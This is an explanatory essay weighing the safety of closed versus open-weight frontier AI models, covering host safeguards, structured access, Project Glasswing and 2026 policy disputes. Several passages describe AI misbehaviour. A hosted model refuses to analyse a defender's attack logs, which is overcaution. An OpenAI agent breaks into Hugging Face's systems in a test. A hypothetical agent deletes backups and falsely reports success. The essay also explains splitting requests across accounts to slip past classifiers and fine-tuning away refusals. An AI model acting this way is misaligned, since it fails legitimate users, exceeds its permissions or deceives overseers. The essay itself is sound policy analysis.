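# Are closed frontier AI models safer than open ones?

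## What open and closed mean, and what "safer" could mean

A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet and get answers back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models this way. An open-weight model is published as files that anyone can download and run elsewhere, as the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models. The name refers to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The dispute over which kind is safer mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because their misuse or malfunction could do the most damage.

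### What the weights are

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are random before training. During training, a computer shows the model pieces of text, compares its guess at the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right guess more likely. After enough of these corrections, the guesses become good. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so whoever has the file and enough computing power has the model.

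The need for "enough computing power" limits who can run a model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so an individual would have to rent servers or use the model through a company that runs it. A university, a large firm, a government or a well-funded criminal group could run it by paying for the computing power.

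Someone who holds a model's weights can do several things that a customer of a hosted service cannot. The simplest is to run the model privately. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists this as a benefit for people with sensitive data, because they don't have to send it to anyone else's servers. Running the model privately also means that no outsider can watch what it is doing or for whom.

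Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. This shifts the weights towards the behaviour in those examples. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt open models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon, but a person with the weights can use fine-tuning to undo that training. They can also remove the parts of the accompanying code that block harmful uses.

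Open and closed models also differ in how closely outsiders can inspect them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model partly by its holder's ability to compute the full set of probabilities that the model assigns for any input, whereas a customer typically sees only the text that comes out. A holder can also record the numbers that pass between the layers while the model works, and change them to see what happens. Researchers call this white-box access, while black-box access means being able only to send requests and read answers. The paper defines a closed model as a whole system with a hidden procedure inside, which may include several models and steps that process the request beforehand or the answer afterwards. A customer who gets an odd answer may be unable to tell which part produced it.

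Finally, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it forever. The host of a closed model can change, repair or withdraw it for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and models, can take a dangerous model down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, though determined people can still find copies saved or posted elsewhere.

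These differences determine which safeguards remain when someone downloads a model. Some safeguards are part of the weights, such as trained refusals and the gaps in knowledge that result when a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data. Others run on the host's servers, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans. A downloaded copy comes with only the first kind. The gaps in knowledge are harder to undo than the refusals. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. The safeguards around a hosted model are also imperfect, since they report that attackers who try to get past safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

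### The range of access

There are several arrangements between a model that no outsider can use and one that an outsider could rebuild from its ingredients. Some developers release a model only to organisations they choose. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, whose strengths include cybersecurity, to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak, according to a CNBC story that appeared in ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC's sources said that the US government had begun to dictate who gets the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases.

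At the open end, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the term "open source AI" for models released with their training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Its example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 published the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, so researchers could add new facts to the training text and watch the model memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Such releases are rare. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. In everyday use, "open source" often means only that the weights are available.

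The table follows the scale that Bengio and colleagues use, with a row added for release to selected organisations.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Release to selected organisations | Chosen partners send requests | See requests, filter, ban, change or withdraw the model | Mythos at first (Anthropic) |
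| Public service | Anyone with an account sends requests, through an app or from their own software | The same | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Public service with retraining | Customers also fine-tune a version that stays on the host's servers | The same | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone runs, retrains, inspects and copies the model | Publish new versions and set licence terms, but recall nothing | Llama 4 (Meta), Kimi K3 (Moonshot) |
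| Weights with data and code | Anyone also studies how training produced the model | The same as for downloadable weights | Olmo (Ai2) |

Licences can restrict how people use the models in the lower rows. Meta's Llama licences, for example, give Meta a legal claim against those who break their conditions, but they do not technically prevent anyone from running the model.

A model can also belong in two rows at once, because a developer can release its weights and also sell it as a monitored service. In its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, Moonshot offered the model immediately through its own apps and its API (the interface through which other software sends requests) and promised the full weights by 27 July. On its own servers, such a developer can filter requests and close accounts, as the host of a closed model can. Other companies may host the same weights with stricter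 safeguards or none, and anyone who downloads them can run them with no host overseeing their use. An open-weight model's safeguards therefore depend on where someone uses it.

### Three meanings of "safer"

People who argue about whether closed models are safer often have different harms in mind. One is misuse. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as deliberately using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use a model to write convincing messages, or an attacker might use it to look for security flaws in a hospital's network. A model is safer in this sense if people do less damage with it, whether because it lacks the ability, it refuses, or someone notices and cuts them off.

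A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. The same paper classes this as a malfunction, a category that runs from unreliability to AI systems ending up outside anyone's control. Malfunctions matter more as models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and take many steps between human checks. Even with an honest user, the risk depends on how the model behaves when the instructions are vague, when something breaks halfway through, or when a forbidden shortcut would finish the job.

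The remaining sense of "safer" is how well anyone can find out how prone a model is to misuse and malfunction. This is part of safety because developers, customers and governments act on what they know, and a fault that nobody has found will not be fixed. Finding faults has become harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected in the tests that developers run before release. It also matters who finds the faults, because a developer may know a great deal about its own model but publish little of it, leaving customers and regulators unable to act on that knowledge.

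A model can be very safe in one of these senses and unsafe in the others. Suppose a company hosts a closed model that looks after other firms' computer systems. Its filters catch nearly every request for attack software, and the company bans accounts that keep trying, so the model does very well on misuse. But once in every 5,000 times that a customer tells it to free up disk space, it deletes the backups and reports that all is in order. The company tested this task 500 times before release and found no failures. With a fault that rare, there was about a nine in ten chance of that result. Each customer who loses backups assumes it was their own mistake. The model therefore does badly on unintended harm, and also on knowledge, because nobody knows about the fault.

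Now suppose the company publishes the weights. A university group runs the disk task 100,000 times on simulated machines, sees about twenty deletions, and works out from the model's internals what triggers them. A patient customer could also have found the deletions by paying for requests to the hosted service, but not their internal cause. People therefore know much more about the model than before. But misuse gets worse, because in the same month a criminal group fine-tunes away the refusals and starts producing attack software on its own servers, where there are no filters and no accounts to ban. The backups are safe again only for users who install the corrected version. We can't say whether the model is now safer than before until we decide how much each kind of harm matters and estimate how likely each was in the first place.

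Unlike real comparisons, the invented case also keeps the model the same and changes only the form of release. The best closed model on the market and the best open-weight one come from different companies and differ in training and ability. If one causes less harm, the form of release may be the reason or may have little to do with it.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The dispute predates 2026, but it became a policy matter in July of that year. On 17 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and said that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot conceded in its launch post that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. Within days there was talk in Washington of limiting Chinese open models. Parts of the administration had tried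 to impose de facto bans before, and K3's release revived the effort, according to Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By 24 July the administration had taken a narrower position, defending open-weight models in general but accusing Moonshot of distillation (training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's), as Axios described in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In August the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary pre-release cybersecurity tests, according to PYMNTS's *White House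 AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). By September, as Mozilla put it, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

Closed models still outperform open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models over time on a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best publicly available closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. For cyber abilities, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates it at 6 to 7 months. All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and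 Raschka points out that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

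## The case that restricting access makes models safer

Because closed models are ahead, their developers can choose, for some months at a time, who may use abilities that nobody else offers. People who want developers to use that choice cautiously argue that a host can filter requests, spot misuse that shows only across many requests or accounts, cut off the people behind it, and repair or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without these measures.

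### What a host can do

Filtering usually relies on a classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers screen for signs of misuse, including attempts to bypass the main model's refusals, and stop it from responding when they find them. The cybersecurity classifier blocks requests to plan an attack, evade defences or develop an exploit (a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw).

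That classifier judges requests one at a time, so an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless. Suppose someone asks how a certain hospital system handles logins, then asks in a separate message for a program that tries many passwords, and makes the remaining requests from two other accounts. Each request could come from an administrator doing routine work. But the host has the records of all three accounts and may notice that they share a payment card and a target.

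Closing accounts also makes an imperfect filter more useful. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts at a harmful request, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If the host closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The attacker can open another account, so the benefit depends largely on how difficult the host makes that.

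In June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to that model and to Mythos 5 because a US government order had barred all foreign nationals from using them, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Anthropic believed that officials thought they knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed how serious the problem was, and both models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island*. The order had an effect because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could control. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, people in other countries would probably have had copies before the order arrived.

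The companies behind the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open-weight models conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that a host can also choose its users, whereas anyone can download a published model anonymously, including people any host would have turned away.

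### Structured access

The argument for restricting access predates the models now in dispute. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), written while he was at the University of Oxford, named the approach. Debate about risky AI research then focused on which code and models to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this focus missed that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

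Publishing only part of the information doesn't work nearly as well. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but they could find a substitute online and then had full use of the model. Shevlane argued that when a technology has both good and bad uses, developers can't allow only the good ones by limiting how much know-how they publish.

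Structured access combines two sorts of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords, banned others, such as spam, and reviewed sensitive ones case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Without them, users could easily remove the use controls, so Shevlane preferred hosting the model to putting any kind of locked file on the user's computer. Researchers had proposed such locks, including encrypted weights and models that stop working properly if someone retrains them, but Shevlane called enforcing rules on a user's own machine "an uphill struggle".

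Shevlane wanted to restrict access to models while still letting outsiders study them. A researcher could, for example, send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. DNA-printing laboratories were a precedent for this kind of controlled access, since they screen orders so that customers can't use the service to make a weapon.

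### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic went further than screening requests and kept a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, and with almost no human guidance, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

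Three of the finds show its ability. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The count of thousands is Anthropic's own, but it also reported that the three projects had fixed these flaws. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't changed its description.

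Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners make software that runs on a large share of the world's computers, so one repair can protect millions of machines.

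The restricted release was meant to give defenders a head start. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, and that a leaked earlier draft of the company's announcement warned of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, the attackers have the easier job, because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. If defenders start months earlier, they will have fixed many of the flaws the model could find by the time attackers get an equally good one.

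This reasoning holds only if a model of a given ability can find a limited number of flaws in a program, so that each repair leaves fewer to find, and if the head start is long enough for users to install the repairs. The head start may be too short, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic found a Mythos-class model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, and sometimes minutes, where this used to take weeks. Anyone slow to update is then in more danger after the repair comes out than before.

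Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and released a version to the public on 9 June (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the head start was about nine weeks. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group had used Mythos from launch day, while the US cybersecurity agency had no access, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The repairs are a real benefit, but it is much harder to say how many attacks the delay prevented.

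Anthropic has since brought the project closer to what Shevlane described. In October 2026 it announced a programme with three levels of access, in which security professionals who qualify can use its most capable models with fewer blocking filters. Glasswing members moved to the programme's Specialized Access tier. The public can also use a Mythos-class model, but its filters interfere with some legitimate security work.

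### What Amodei said in July 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view of open weights in a statement on its website on 27 July, during the argument over Kimi K3. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to carry out attacks are not legitimate American businesses.

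Amodei's main concern, ahead of misuse, was that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain lasting military superiority or repress their own people. He wrote that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to this danger, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. The leading advocate of restricted access therefore thinks the worst case could be a closed model. This is consistent with the argument for restriction, because restriction leaves control with the host, and how much safety it provides depends on the host's intentions.

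Amodei's second concern was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems and act against their developers' intentions. Here Amodei thought that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. But Amodei wanted testing to settle whether they add risk, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

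Amodei's disagreement with the July letter was therefore fairly narrow. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control, but rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

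If that is right, a head start like the one Glasswing offered would help much less in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution, and nobody can prepare one for every virus an attacker might choose. Restriction would have to last for years, rather than a few months, to give the same protection. But the example is a prediction about more capable models, and Amodei offered it as a worry to test.

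Amodei asked for three measures: tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thought China might agree to it, at least for biological weapons. None of the three measures would stop a developer from publishing a model simply because its weights are open.

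### The delays of late 2026

By the second half of 2026, developers were also holding back their own models. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5 and heavily used by its staff. Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but does not stop it from malfunctioning while staff use it.

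Anthropic disclosed further measures on 30 November. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, until January. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable ones, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

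The training delay is weak evidence for closed models in particular, since a developer that plans to publish its weights can postpone training just as easily. The release pause is more relevant, because waiting for better classifiers only makes sense if the model will stay on servers where the classifiers can run.

Amodei called the six weeks of the training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, as Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group suspects that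 its model slightly underestimates the effect. Both views could be right, since a company might lose much of its lead in six weeks while the arrival of dangerous abilities barely changes. The estimate also excludes any benefit from the delay's main purpose, which is to improve security so that nobody steals the weights.

The forecasters expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, a trial rule that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. They projected that if developers followed such a rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, they estimated delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Such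 a wait restricts the developer's own use of its model, and no rule about outside customers could replace it.

### Whether the profit motive undermines the case

Closed developers charge for access, so they stand to gain if people come to regard restriction as the responsible choice. Amodei acknowledged in the July statement that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been the aim. Investors also don't always abandon a company for being cautious. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the November announcement, though the rise alone doesn't show why people were buying.

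This is a good reason to doubt a company's word on things only it can see, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is or how well its filters work, but not to reject the argument itself. Whether anyone can recall a downloaded file doesn't depend on who profits from the answer, and the companies that signed the July letter gave the same answer as Anthropic. Some of those companies have interests of their own. The State of AI noted that Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a few providers serve everyone.

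The profit motive also doesn't explain everything that closed developers do. A company that wanted only revenue would keep its weights private and sell access to as many customers as possible, so it would have little reason to withhold Mythos from most of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintained that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, granted that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but added that at other times it doesn't.

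That inconsistency is a more serious problem for the case than the motive. The safety benefit depends on the host being willing to ban paying customers and take profitable models offline, even though it loses money each time. Shevlane anticipated this problem and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of the developer, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubted that publishing a model would spread power as widely as people assume. Everyone would be free to use the model, but they would have no say in how others use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most.

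OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter, although they sell mostly closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A company's business model therefore doesn't determine its position on restricting other people's models. The letter asked Washington to leave open weights alone but did not require the signatories to release any, so the signatures are not evidence that either company thinks it would be safe to publish its own strongest model.

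## The case that closed models are not inherently safer

The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also contains the best-known statement of the opposing view. It says that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Read literally, this is hardly controversial. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get round its safeguards. The dispute is about what this implies for the choice between closed and open models.

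### The argument step by step

Put in order, the sceptics' reasons come to five premises:

1. Restricting access to a model prevents misuse only while the restriction holds.
2. Restrictions can fail. Someone may steal or leak the weights, use the hosted model without permission, or copy its abilities by distillation.
3. Outsiders may never learn of failures inside a closed company, or may be unable to check what the company says about them.
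4. Restriction also keeps out people who would use the model for defence or study its faults.
5. When many organisations depend on a few closed providers, one failure can harm all of them at once.

Sceptics conclude that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safer.

The premise that restriction protects only while it holds is almost true by definition, but it is slightly too strong because some benefits outlast the restriction. For example, the flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired will stay repaired even if someone steals Mythos. The other four premises are factual claims, and each is true at least sometimes, so the argument depends on how often things go wrong and how badly.

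Model weights can leak even when a developer restricts access to them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) recounts that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a week later they were on the public internet. But Meta had given the weights to many outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence that weights kept on a developer's servers would also leak. A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

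Hidden failures are the hardest to measure because outsiders can count only those that become public. Publishing a model's weights would help outsiders find some of them by letting anyone test the model freely, but they still wouldn't know whether someone had broken into the developer's systems or how its unreleased models had behaved. An open-weight developer can keep quiet about either as easily as a closed one.

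Keeping the weights private also does not make a model behave well. Scott Alexander, a blogger who is neutral on open weights, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody currently knows how to align AI. The big companies therefore do not have AI under control, even before hobbyists get open weights.

The risk of theft reduces the benefit of keeping a model closed, but excluding defenders can make a closed model more dangerous than a public one. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would carry out ten serious attacks a month with a model if its weights were public, and one a month if it stayed closed. Over six months, that is 60 attacks against 6. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that someone steals the weights on the first day and spreads them among attackers, the expected number of attacks with the closed model rises to about 22, which is still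 far below 60. But defenders could use the public model too. If they prevented more than 38 attacks with it in those six months, publishing the weights would be safer.

Showing that closed models can be stolen supports the claim that they are not inherently safer, but most closed models could still be safer than most open ones. To establish that open models are safer, a sceptic would also have to show that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do. People with enough skill and computing power would have to examine the models, and their fixes would have to reach the people running copies. These gains would also have to outweigh the damage from copies that someone has altered to cause harm.

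The signatories start from the conclusion that closed models are not inherently safer, then go further, suggesting that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They cite no figures or incidents to support this.

### Who signed the letter, and what they stood to gain

The letter came out on 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, but mentions neither Moonshot nor China (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Microsoft shepherded it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Published counts of signatories differ because organisations kept joining. Nvidia's posted version lists 25, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Willison gave the number as 235 on 2 August, and an August version on Microsoft's site lists 273, with OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX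 among the additions.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories say that open weights save start-ups and universities from having to train their own models, keep prices down and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. Their two-paragraph safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that many teams working on the same open model can find weaknesses and develop safeguards that one company would miss. They want rules to address "real and demonstrated harms".

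*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) argued that everyone who spoke out against a ban on Chinese models had a business interest in doing so. Companies that run open models could become Nvidia's main market, because OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Replit, which builds its service on other firms' models, benefits from open models because they are cheaper and it can adapt them. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Forlini suspects that the company fears officials deciding which models a company may offer.

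Nvidia's interest has grown since then. In September its chief executive, Huang, announced a deal to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Hugging Face also signed the letter, and its site hosts more than 3 million models. Huang, who says he co-wrote the letter, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Like Anthropic's interest in restriction, Nvidia's interest does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

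### Defenders and the burden of proof

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) offered the sort of evidence that the letter lacks. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* reports that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, a commercially hosted model refused to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face used an open model, GLM 5.2. Ng considered this a clear example of open models increasing safety by making cyber defence easier.

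The case shows that safeguards can fail a defender when it most needs help. Using an open model also let Hugging Face keep the logs, and the credentials in them, on its own machines, which a more permissive hosted model would not have allowed. But Hugging Face needed only one open model good enough for the job. This is a reason to want some capable open models to exist, and a much weaker reason to publish the most capable ones. An intruder could also have used GLM 5.2, with just as few refusals.

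Ng prefers to talk about responsible use rather than safe models, and compares AI to a hammer, which helps or harms depending mostly on how people use it. If that is right, it matters a great deal who has access to a model, and only someone who hosts the model can control that.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay by Ben Brooks, argues that uncertain risks do not justify keeping open models behind the frontier. The argument does not depend on open models being safer. Brooks concedes that, all else equal, the open version of a model is easier to misuse and alter, and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it. OpenAI had just released an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta was citing safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

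Brooks wants governments to allow powerful open models by default, and to restrict them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Attacks can also be stopped without restricting the model, since banks can block payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and firms that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys from them. If all frontier models were closed, workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism".

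Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That no longer holds, at least for cyberattacks, because within eight months Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in every major operating system. Evidence of harm may arrive only after a release, when nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so waiting for good evidence is riskier with open models than with closed ones.

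Brooks's partial answer is that governments could, if necessary, require independent testing before release and a written justification for the decision. This is close to the mandatory testing Amodei asked for a year later. Brooks and Amodei could still disagree about a model whose tests are inconclusive, since Brooks puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it.

### Dependence on a few companies

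Three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US businesses' AI use through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, one of the letter's first signatories. The signatories warn that such concentration creates single points of failure, parts whose breakdown brings down everything that relies on them.

The power that lets a closed model's host cut off every attacker at once can also cut off every defender. This happened in June 2026, when a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order covered foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The order abruptly took away a model that the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

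The damage depends on how easily customers can switch models. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available in June. A company that had built its security work around Mythos 5 would have suffered far more than one that used Fable 5 to draft emails.

Open weights remove this danger, since no order can switch off a model that people already hold, but many products can still share one fault. By August 2025 developers had published more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers, and a fault in the original could appear in many of them. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that when developers share neither data nor code, their design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the weights, and that heavy reuse of the same models makes this worse.

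Closed models also concentrate power in their developers. A developer can ban a customer for misuse, but customers have no similar way to restrain the developer. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that there is no open research ecosystem if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive labs. The London policy institute Chatham House has published a stronger argument, that concentration of power is a fundamental AI risk and that only spreading access to the technology and its use can reduce it.

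Elizabeth Seger is more doubtful about that remedy. According to Tech Policy Press, she worked on model sharing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and is now at Demos, a British think tank. In a 2023 paper, she and her colleagues agree that society has very good reasons to spread influence over AI, since the major labs are unelected and mainly serve their own interests and their shareholders'. Publishing a model lets many more people adapt it and puts competitive pressure on the large companies, but it does not give those people the means to train the next one. The computing power alone for a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million at the time, and the paper cites a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years.

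Publishing a model can even strengthen the company that releases it. Outside developers improve the model, and the company builds their improvements into its own products and can hire people who already know its tools. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, by David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, finds that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, similarly criticizes two industry letters that seem to contradict each other but point towards the same future.

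Seger and colleagues would rather change who makes the decisions, and suggest public deliberation about when to release a model, democratically selected boards inside the large labs, and regulation. These measures can apply to a company that keeps its weights private, so the concentration argument is a better reason to supervise closed developers than to publish any particular model.

### The comparison with open-source software

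The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Such software now supports most of the internet. They say it showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and they expect the same to hold for AI.

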